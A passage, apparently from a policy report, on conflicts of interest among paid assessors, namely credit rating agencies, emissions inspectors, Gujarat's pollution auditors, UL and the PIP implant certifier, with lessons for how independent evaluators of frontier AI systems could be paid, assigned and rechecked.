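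The rating market does not closely match Strausz's assumption that buyers discover every false certificate after they buy and never trust that certifier again. Bolton and colleagues cite a report that Moody's operating margin had exceeded 50% for six years by 2008, so the company had a great deal to lose. Yet many mortgage securities that the three large agencies had rated AAA collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Investors could not easily punish all three at once, and the agencies still had 94% of outstanding ratings 15 years later.

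### Shopping for a rating

Bolton and colleagues' model adds investors who take ratings at face value. Some may be careless, but others have little reason to check, such as a fund manager whose pay barely depends on the fund's returns. The issuer sees each proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and pays the agency only if the rating is published.

In their model, half of all investments are good and half are bad. An agency's analysis is right with probability e, and a bad investment defaults with probability d. An agency that gives a good rating despite a bad signal suffers a loss of reputation, R, if the investment defaults. It therefore gains from inflating the rating if:

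fee > e × d × R

Suppose e is 80% and R is $2 million. If a quarter of bad investments default, the agency's expected loss from inflating a rating is $400,000, which is more than a fee of $300,000. In a boom, when only a tenth default, the expected loss falls to $160,000 and inflating the rating is profitable. There are also more trusting investors in a boom, which raises the fee an issuer will pay for a good rating.

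A second agency should give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a favorable rating. The table extends the earlier shopping example and leaves rating inflation aside. As before, honest assessors each have an independent 20% chance of passing a bad product. The example now also assumes that they pass a good product 80% of the time, that half of all products are good, and that the seller publishes a single pass if it gets one.

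| Assessors available | Chance that a good product gets a pass | Chance that a bad product gets a pass | Share of passed products that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 40% |

With five assessors, a pass is much weaker evidence than with one. But if sellers must publish every result, the chance that a product is bad falls to about 6% when buyers see that both of two assessors passed it. Whether a second assessor helps or harms buyers therefore depends mostly on whether sellers can hide results.

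Assessors that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, so shopping for a favorable assessment is less effective in practice than the table suggests. This also makes a second opinion less useful to an honest buyer.

Bolton and colleagues found that two agencies served the market worse than one across a wide range of assumptions. The result depends on investors being trusting and on issuers being free to reject a rating without paying for it. But hidden ratings can mislead careful investors too. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, assume that all investors are rational and allow for bias when they decide what to pay. Issuers in their model still hide bad ratings when investors can't tell how many agencies an issuer approached, and the published ratings become less informative. If investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose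 it. A public record of every agency an issuer approached might therefore achieve much of what full disclosure would.

Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged in the 2000s that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three large agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, charging upfront removes the reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from hiding the ones they dislike. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also make disclosure of ratings compulsory. They would add some oversight of methods, since an agency that is sure of its fee may put less effort into its analysis.

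A stronger remedy would let someone other than the issuer choose the agency. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a December 2012 report to Congress on assigned ratings, but the SEC never adopted such a system. Experiments with factory pollution audits have since tested a similar change.

### What happened when a new agency grew

Fitch's growth gave researchers a way to test these models. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used data from the mid-1990s to 2006 to compare industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller share of company ratings. Where Fitch's share was higher, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. These findings are consistent with the shopping and reputation models.

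However, Fitch did not gain business at random and may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already rising for some other reason. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) examined the same growth and found no evidence of inflated ratings after accounting for lasting differences between industries. The case against competition in rating company bonds is therefore weaker than its frequent citation suggests.

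Insurer ratings provide the clearest example of a stricter entrant. A.M. Best had a near-monopoly on rating insurers until S&P entered the market. In *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that insurers needed greater financial strength to get a similar rating from S&P. The insurers that sought a second rating were also better than average for their A.M. Best grade, so they had the most to gain from a stricter test. This closely resembles competition in Lizzeri's model.

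A new rating probably served a different purpose in each market. A strong insurer that already had a good grade from A.M. Best would gain nothing from a second one that was easy to get. But a company whose bonds S&P rated investment grade and Moody's rated junk could benefit from a favourable rating from Fitch. Many investors' rules used the lower of two ratings but the middle one of three, so Fitch's rating could lift the bond into investment grade. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, found that a third rating mattered mainly for settling whether a bond counted as investment grade and added little information about risk. Lenient agencies may therefore enter markets where customers need to reach a fixed threshold, and strict agencies may enter those where customers want to stand out.

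Evidence from structured finance, where banks package loans into bonds, is less favourable to the agencies. A few banks arranged most of these deals. In one SEC sample of subprime mortgage securities, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Bolton and colleagues cite He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies rated large issuers' deals more favourably. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that agencies often adjusted the results of their own models, usually upwards.

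### What happened when issuers began to pay

The switch to issuer payment provides cleaner evidence, because S&P and Moody's made it at different times. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

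Comparing the same bonds rules out safer borrowers as the explanation for the rise. S&P raised its ratings only where it had most to gain, on bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit. That pattern, more than the rise itself, suggests that S&P became less accurate, because a general correction of overly harsh ratings would have affected other bonds too. The study covers one switch by one agency, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size elsewhere.

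### Whether monitoring kept ratings current

Annual reviews should work better for bonds than for AI systems, because most companies change more slowly. If an issuer's finances change materially once every two years on average, an annual review will keep its rating current about 79% of the time, the same as with monthly tests of the AI system in the earlier example.

In several famous failures, the agencies acted very late:

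| Company | Failure | What the large agencies had done |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 2 December 2001 | Cut it to junk four days earlier |
| WorldCom | 21 July 2002 | Cut it to junk about ten weeks earlier |
| Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008 | Still rated it investment grade |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 10 March 2023 | Moody's had cut its parent company's rating two days earlier, but kept it at investment grade |

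These cases are memorable because the agencies were wrong, so they can't show how often monitoring fails. In most years, well under 1% of investment-grade companies default. A fair test would also count the companies that recovered after an agency downgraded them too soon.

Agencies have some good reasons to wait before downgrading a company. Investors dislike ratings that change every month, and a downgrade can itself cause a crisis. Some of Enron's lenders could demand their money back if it lost its investment-grade rating, so an agency that downgraded it on a suspicion might have bankrupted a company that could have survived.

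Other delays are harder to defend. GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* describes an agency that postponed several downgrades of structured deals to give the issuers time to restructure them. In examinations that ended in 2024, SEC staff found that a small agency had missed deadlines for its annual reviews and had kept a rating in place after three quarters without the financial information it needed. In these cases, an issuer or investor could have paid for continuous monitoring and received an outdated rating.

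In monitoring its existing ratings, KBRA made about 155,770 decisions to confirm, raise or lower them from 2011 to the end of 2025. It left the rating unchanged in 88.5% of these decisions, raised it in 9.1% and lowered it in 2.4%. Upgrades are to be expected even without leniency, because the safest part of an asset-backed deal often becomes safer as borrowers repay their loans.

A more informative comparison is between the large agencies, which are paid by issuers, and Egan-Jones, which sold its early ratings to investors. Egan-Jones, founded in 1995, cut Enron to junk weeks before the large agencies did. *Differential Properties in the Ratings of Certified versus Non-Certified Bond-Rating Agencies* (Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman, 2006) found that its ratings generally responded to news sooner than those of Moody's.

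Who pays the agency may not explain all of the difference. Egan-Jones did not yet have official recognition, so few contracts or regulations depended on its ratings and it could change them freely. Moody's had to consider the consequences of a sudden downgrade. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) avoids part of this problem by comparing S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. It reports that S&P's ratings became more responsive to risk after Egan-Jones arrived. A competitor that issuers can't hire may improve S&P's work, because it exposes ratings that are slow to change without letting issuers shop for higher ones.

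### Private ratings and the limit on large clients

Having investors pay for ratings works only if they want accurate ones. Insurers invest in bonds, but American rules let them hold less capital against higher-rated bonds, so a generous rating can save them money. Many insurers now rely on private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors.

American insurance regulators reviewed 8,229 securities with private ratings in 2024, up from 3,879 in 2023, according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) by SFA, a trade association for structured finance. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, and the SEC's staff observed that Egan-Jones and KBRA issue the majority. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Bank for International Settlements had warned of possible systematic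 inflation in ratings of private loans, and ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, includes the report in a list of documents. Outsiders can't easily check whether the ratings are inflated because they rarely see them.

Some small agencies have also struggled to keep sales staff away from analysts. SEC examiners found that a senior employee involved in sales at one agency had urged an analyst to change many ratings, and that the agency then held a hurried meeting to change them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings, but it sent the employee a warning letter and tightened its rules.

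The SEC also bars an agency from rating a client that supplies 10% or more of its annual net revenue (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026). Egan-Jones asked for a temporary exemption after a client requested an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025, but the SEC refused in March 2026 (SEC, 2026).

The rule addresses the danger that Enron posed to Andersen's Houston office. It also favours large agencies, because a small one may have to turn away a client that would let it grow. An agency needs at least 11 clients to keep each below 10% of its revenue. Evaluators of frontier AI could hardly meet such a rule on developers' fees alone, and would need other income, such as the pooled funding that some reformers propose.

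## Vehicle emissions tests and factory pollution audits

A second inspector can check a test of a car's exhaust or a factory's waste water by measuring again, whereas researchers rarely know what the right credit rating would have been. Studies of vehicle and factory inspections therefore give some of the best evidence on how competition and payment affect private assessors. They include a large experiment in which someone other than the inspected company chose and paid the auditor.

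### Why Californian garages helped cars pass

In most of California in the early 1990s, drivers needed an emissions certificate every two years from a private garage, service station or car dealer. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) used records of individual inspections to show that these businesses tended to fail too few cars, even though they could earn money repairing the ones that failed.

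For comparison, state officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no penalty for drivers whose cars failed. Allowing for differences between the cars, inspectors at private businesses lowered the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. An inspector could help a car pass by warming up the engine before measuring the exhaust, or by being lenient when checking the emissions equipment.

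Some owners may also have prepared their cars for a scheduled test, but one exception suggests this doesn't explain the whole gap. Newer cars inspected at new-car dealers failed about as often there as in the officials' tests. The manufacturer's warranty covered emissions repairs on those cars, so a failure cost the owner little and brought the dealer paid work.

Failure rates were also higher at chain stores and at businesses with many inspectors. An inspector at a large business gains little personally when one customer returns. That customer matters more at a small garage, much as one big client matters more to an audit partner with few clients.

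Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, examined how customers reward leniency. The data covered 7,519 cars inspected at 29 neighbouring businesses in Fresno in autumn 1992, and about a third of the cars could be matched to an inspection two years earlier. Among drivers who had used one of the 29 businesses in 1990, 72% of those who had passed returned to it in 1992, compared with 56% of those who had failed. The difference is clear, although both figures are too high because they leave out drivers who went outside the 29 businesses in 1992.

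Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a business about $47 a month in inspection profits. The business might earn some of that back by repairing the car, since more than 90% of cars that failed were retested at the same place. The inspectors' leniency suggests that repeat business usually mattered more than income from repairs.

A different explanation is that people who often change garages also drive dirtier cars. Hubbard tested this by looking at cars new to Fresno, whose owners had presumably moved recently, and found these cars were no more likely to fail. Another is that garages treated returning customers harshly when those customers had failed before, but the data showed no sign of that either.

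The tests had some value despite their leniency. Of the cars that failed in 1990, 42% failed again in 1992, compared with 16% of those that had passed.

### Nearby rivals in New York State

Hubbard's work shows that customers can reward leniency, but not whether more competition increases leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied that question using 28 million tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price.

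The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They then compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, neighbourhood and year. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points.

With each additional rival, about one failure in 80 became a pass. The effect on the overall pass rate seems tiny partly because 93% of cars passed anyway. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and the predicted pass rate kept rising until the sixth.

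A higher pass rate does not prove cheating, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether it rose most where stations had the best opportunity and the strongest motive to cheat. The opportunity depended on a car's age. Cars in the study had an onboard computer that records faults, and a mechanic can erase these records just before a test. Erasing them also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the car. A car from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators still unset, but a newer car could have only one, which made this way of cheating harder.

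| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations and cars | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| New stations | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06, not clearly different from zero |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

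The difference between older and newer cars is the most convincing result. The effect disappears at the model year in which the rule changed, which would not happen if stations in busy areas just had better mechanics or cars in better condition. The results for new stations and luxury cars also fit. New stations need customers quickly, since 40% close within a year, and owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations.

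The fleet result is less clear-cut than Bennett and colleagues suggest. At stations that test only fleet vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans, the pass rate fell with each neighbouring station, by much more than it rose at other stations. Neighbours should make no difference to these stations, because they have no customers to lose. City fleets may work their vehicles harder, but the gap suggests dense areas differ in ways the adjustments did not capture. Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't definitively show cause and effect, because stations choose where to open.

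They calculate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2% of all failures, far less than the halving that Hubbard found in California. One more nearby rival therefore seems to matter much less than letting drivers choose their inspector at all, since a driver who wants a lenient station can easily travel further than 0.2 miles.

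New York's experience also shows that a fixed fee does not keep inspectors honest if customers still choose them. The fee was small compared with what a loyal customer was worth. Bennett and colleagues cite annual service and repair costs of more than $2,200 for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, and gross margins on repairs of about 50%.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered the state's most polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

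The scheme required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. They could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely used them.

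Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

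1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

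Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and remeasured pollution in both groups. The percentages below come from their regression estimates:

| System | Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | Readings within the limit when rechecked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
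| Plant hires the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had also favoured readings that would not attract attention. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution when the plant had not hired them, so better auditors did not cause the change. The difference is strong evidence that the firms knew how to audit properly but had little reason to under the old system.

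Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The improvement came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the experiment, nevertheless describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollution.

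The average fall also depends on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Both results make sense because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

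The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. The benefit estimate relies on rough figures for the harm from pollution, and the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent to pollute less.

### Why no single part gets the credit

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing the parts separately would have needed many more plants and included combinations the researchers thought unlikely to work.

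Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, a practice that is a main cause of inflated assessments in economists' models. But if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements, an assigned auditor may still invent them. A higher fee without rechecks gives a dishonest auditor more money for the same false report. If plants still choose their auditors, rechecks must deter false reports enough to outweigh the extra business that a lenient reputation brings.

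Some evidence concerns individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, but did not jump at the other plants. This suggests the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing and something else could have changed that season. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if they had recently had a reading rechecked there, probably because they realised it could happen again.

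Fixed fees did not keep New York's stations strict, so a central fund would probably have achieved little in Gujarat if plants had still chosen their own auditors.

Not every plant wanted a false report, however. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. Strong insurers similarly sought ratings from a stricter agency, but in Gujarat the demand for accuracy was too weak to keep audit reports accurate across the market.

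### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, and the High Court permitted it in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. New software began assigning auditors across the state that year, so neither plants nor officials could choose them. Plants pay a fixed fee.

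The regulator did not introduce the double-checking. 3ie, which had helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials still reviewed the audit reports themselves and that nobody remeasured pollution at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thought a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

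As of 2019, Gujarat was using an untested audit system. An auditor no longer had to please the plant to win its business the next year, but it could still save money by skipping the measurements or take a bribe to change them. No public study appears to show how accurate the reports have been since 2015. Even the full package ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that rechecks might become less effective if the people doing them began to collude with auditors.

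Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing, partly because they had no existing auditors to assign. In August 2025 the national government issued rules that also assign registered auditors at random. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal analysis by two students, a government official's report prevails when it conflicts with an auditor's, and the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. The official's report could serve as a recheck if it rests on fresh measurements, but otherwise the rule lets an official overrule an honest auditor.

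No later trial appears to have repeated the auditor experiment, but researchers have tested other ways to reduce pollution in Gujarat. During the audit experiment, they also had the regulator inspect some plants more often. A project summary on Grantome, a website that reposts grant records, describes the improvement in compliance as modest and costly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. The extra inspections mostly reached plants that had little reason to change.

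A later experiment in Surat involved 344 factories that were installing devices to measure soot and dust continuously. Half joined a market that required permits for their pollution, and they cut it by 20% to 30% compared with the others. The comparison factories were also part of the monitoring programme, so the difference shows the effect of charging for pollution, not of continuous measurement by itself.

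### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest they studied exists in every market for third-party audits, but they caution that their results may not carry over to other industries. The first difficulty in applying the results to AI is rechecking auditors' work. In Gujarat, the limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent inspectors using the same equipment should get similar readings. Evaluators of frontier AI have no such agreed limits or measures.

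Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be especially risky without an agreed measure. The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for matching the second reading, which was a reasonable guide to the truth. Under the same formula, an AI evaluator would lose pay for finding a danger that the second evaluator missed, so evaluators would soon learn to report what they expected others to find.

Some AI tests are easier to repeat than a pollution reading. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can save the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested. A second evaluator could then rerun the tests on that version and check the reported scores. This would expose invented or selectively reported results, though it would not show whether the first evaluator chose the right tests.

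Another problem is that there are few frontier developers, which makes random assignment and random rechecks less effective. Gujarat's experiment had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms, so an auditor had many other plants to work for and no plant could predict which auditor it would get. If only two or three evaluators can assess deception in AI, a developer can get to know them all, and assigning them at random adds little independence. A regulator that oversaw five audits a year and gave each a 20% chance of a recheck would recheck none in about a third of years, so it would do better to recheck all five.

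Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of learning time, as in auditing company accounts. Assigning an embedded evaluator for two or three years would work better than randomly assigning a new one each year, provided the developer couldn't end the assignment early or influence the next one.

Central payment is easier to transfer because it needs neither an agreed measure nor a large market. It is also part of the clearinghouse some reformers propose for AI evaluators. But a central fund can't make a developer open its systems to an evaluator it dislikes. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close for failing to file an audit, yet around 30% of the plants in the experiment filed none in a given year. Some said they hadn't filed because the rules did not apply to them.

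The full package would suit audits of hiring algorithms much better. New York City has many employers to audit, and a second auditor could check the impact ratios against the same data. The city could assign the auditors, set a fee that covers careful work and have someone recalculate a fifth of the ratios from employers' original records. It would also need to act on the worst results, because the plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution were mostly those facing the greatest threat of punishment by the regulator.

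## Product safety and medical device certification

Product certifiers test a sample, let the manufacturer put a certification mark on every unit, and then visit the factory to see whether the units still match the sample. These visits check the product, whereas the engineers in the Gujarat experiment checked the auditors by remeasuring a fifth of their readings. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in 1894 with the backing of American fire insurers, started a label service in 1906 for products that needed frequent inspection.

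### From the test sample to the factory visit

Before a toaster can carry the UL mark, UL's engineers test a sample against a safety standard and record how it is built, including its main components. When production starts, an engineer compares the toasters coming off the line with that record. If the manufacturer later wants to change the design, it has to submit the change to UL, according to *Follow-Up Services*, a guide from UL Solutions, the commercial company that now does the testing.

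UL doesn't normally announce its later visits. Under its surveillance rules (UL, 2023), the engineer picks samples at random, checks that the factory has calibrated its instruments and may watch the manufacturer's own tests. If a toaster doesn't match the record, the engineer issues a variation notice. UL then expects the manufacturer to deal with all affected toasters that carry the mark, for example by modifying them, and to fix the cause (UL, 2014). A manufacturer that stops meeting the programme's requirements loses the right to use the mark. AIUC-1 also has quarterly retests, but no published rules on what happens after a failure.

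The interval between visits determines how many bad products reach customers. If a fault starts at a random time and the next visit catches it, it lasts half the interval on average. A factory that makes 10,000 toasters a month would make about 60,000 faulty ones with annual visits, and 15,000 with quarterly visits. UL varies the frequency of visits by product type, production volume and the manufacturer's record.

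UL Solutions earns more from ongoing certification than from the original tests. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes 33% of its $3.1 billion revenue (about $1.02 billion) to ongoing certification and 28% (about $870 million) to certification testing. Manufacturers must pass the tests to get the UL mark and continuing inspections to keep it.

UL has also changed how it charges. It used to bill many manufacturers separately for inspections, sample tests and variation notices, so it earned more when it found a fault. UL Solutions' *UL Mark Certification Service FAQs* describes a quarterly fee that covers use of the mark and regular visits. Manufacturers no longer have reason to suspect that UL looks for faults in order to charge more. But an extra visit now costs UL money and brings in no extra revenue, so the quality of inspection depends more on UL's concern for its reputation.

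### How American law protected UL

Early rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, required employers to use certified versions of many kinds of equipment. The rules stated or implied that the certificate had to come from UL or Factory Mutual, another laboratory with roots in insurance. Other laboratories complained that this reduced their business, as OSHA has acknowledged.

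OSHA adopted a procedure for recognising other laboratories in 1973 but never used it, partly because of the expense. A private laboratory sued, and in 1983 a court ordered the agency to remove the names of the two laboratories, according to OSHA's *NRTL Program History and Background*. *Lenny and Goliath*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, quotes OSHA's admission in January 1984 that it had created a duopoly, and that "this duopoly may be a monopoly" because only one of the two laboratories tested some of the equipment.

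OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988) deleted the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and set out how any laboratory could apply for recognition. Both received temporary recognition for five years, after which UL had to apply for renewal like its rivals. OSHA recognised the first laboratory under the new system in 1989, and by January 2020 there were 19, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) by Intertek, a competitor of UL.

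OSHA published its criteria for recognizing laboratories, which the SEC did not do for credit rating agencies, and this probably made entry easier. A rival laboratory can also certify products to standards that UL wrote, so it has to persuade buyers to accept its mark but not a new standard. But the number of laboratories doesn't show how much business UL lost, and there appear to be no public figures on market shares in American certification.

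UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The non-profit UL Standards & Engagement still controls most of the shareholder votes. It also develops the UL standards, so it benefits when a new standard creates demand for UL Solutions' tests. AIUC has a similar conflict of interest with its own standard, AIUC-1.

### Why no four firms dominate testing

UL belongs to the testing, inspection and certification industry, whose largest companies inspect ships, food, lifts and factories as well as consumer products. The table gives revenues for 2025. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, including those in TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026) and a DEKRA announcement (2026). The SGS figure comes from a less established source, Robotics Press' *SGS's Quiet Robotics Infrastructure Play*.

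| Company | Home country | Revenue in 2025 | Rough share of outsourced testing worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | Switzerland | CHF 6.9 billion | 4.5% |
| Bureau Veritas | France | €6.5 billion | 4.0% |
| DEKRA | Germany | €4.4 billion | 2.7% |
| TÜV Rheinland | Germany | €3.0 billion | 1.9% |
| UL Solutions | United States | $3.1 billion | 1.8% |

The shares are based on a market of about $174 billion, midway between SGS's estimates of $160 billion for 2023 and $190 billion for 2027. Bureau Veritas estimates that the outsourced market is smaller, at about $115 billion, or half of a $230 billion total. Aventis Advisors' *TIC Industry Analysis 2026* gives both firms' estimates and puts the combined revenue of the ten largest firms at $44 billion, which is about 25% of the market on SGS's figures and 38% on Bureau Veritas's. Even if one firm had the whole 38%, it would add only 1,444 points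 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, compared with a total of about 2,360 for FTSE 100 audits.

SHV, the Dutch group that owns the certifier Kiwa, reports that local and mid-sized companies still do most outsourced testing and certification. One reason is that a manufacturer can divide its work. A multinational needs a single opinion on its group accounts, but it can send its toasters to UL and its toys to a local laboratory. Different tests also need different equipment, and a machine that measures radio interference cannot detect lead in paint. UL alone can certify against more than 4,000 standards and holds over 650 accreditations.

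Ownership has also slowed mergers. According to MNI's *CREDIT UPDATE* (2025), a note for bond investors, the TÜV companies and DEKRA are harder to buy because trade bodies own them. Large firms have mostly grown through small purchases. UL, for example, made 56 acquisitions from 2010 to 2025 for about $1.3 billion, an average of $23 million each. Bureau Veritas discussed merging with Intertek and then with SGS, but reached no deal with either.

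The investment firm EQT agreed in June 2026 to buy Intertek for about £9.3 billion, according to Investegate's *Recommended Final Cash Offer*. The European Commission cleared the purchase in December under its simplified procedure and found no competition concerns (The Brussels Times, *EU watchdog approves major assurance sector deal under simplified merger review*, 2026). The deal changes Intertek's owner but does not merge it with another large certifier.

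Worldwide market shares can make a manufacturer's choice of certifier look wider than it is, because they include laboratories that test unrelated products such as toasters. A company that makes breast implants needs a certifier officially recognized for that kind of device, and there may be only a few.

### What TÜV Rheinland did not check

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to many thousands of women. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had filled implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. EU law required PIP to get approval for such devices from a *notified body*, an outside organisation, usually private, that a national government has authorised to assess products. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland for this.

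TÜV Rheinland mainly had to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making the implants, and to examine their design documents. Its inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They did not examine finished implants or PIP's business records. PIP's founder later admitted telling staff to hide the industrial silicone from the inspectors.

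A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that unannounced visits, product tests and a proper review of PIP's records could have exposed the fraud. PIP could clear a storeroom before an announced visit, but it would have had to fake years of invoices to hide what it was buying. A laboratory could also have analysed an implant taken from the production line, much as UL's engineers select toasters for testing.

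German courts rejected Schmitt's claim in 2013 and again on appeal. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of certifiers. The Court ruled on 16 February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records (European Court of Justice, 2017). But a certifier with evidence of a possible fault had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations.

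This gave certifiers an incentive to look less closely, because they were then less likely to find evidence that obliged them to look further. The court did hold that certifiers exist to protect patients, not just to serve the manufacturers who pay them. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court left national courts to decide whether patients could sue the certifier directly.

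National courts reached different conclusions. In France, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. In Germany, Schmitt lost her case, but in 2020 the country's highest civil court accepted in another PIP case that a certifier could in principle be liable.

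Liability gives a certifier a reason to be careful even when it does not fear losing customers. It also raises the cost of entering the market, because a small certifier may not be able to insure itself against claims from thousands of patients. An AI evaluator would face the same problem if courts let people harmed by a model sue whoever had called it safe.

### Stricter certifiers and longer queues

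PIP strongly influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). The 2017 regulation requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, in addition to their regular audits. UL visits far more often. If unannounced visits were five years apart, a fraud that began at a random time and that only such a visit would expose would last two and a half years on average.

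The regulation also made every certifier apply again for permission to assess devices. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in judging each applicant. The EU had around 80 medical device certifiers in 2012, but only about 20 had passed the new process when the regulation took effect in May 2021. Tougher standards don't account for the whole fall, since some firms chose not to apply and Brexit removed the British ones.

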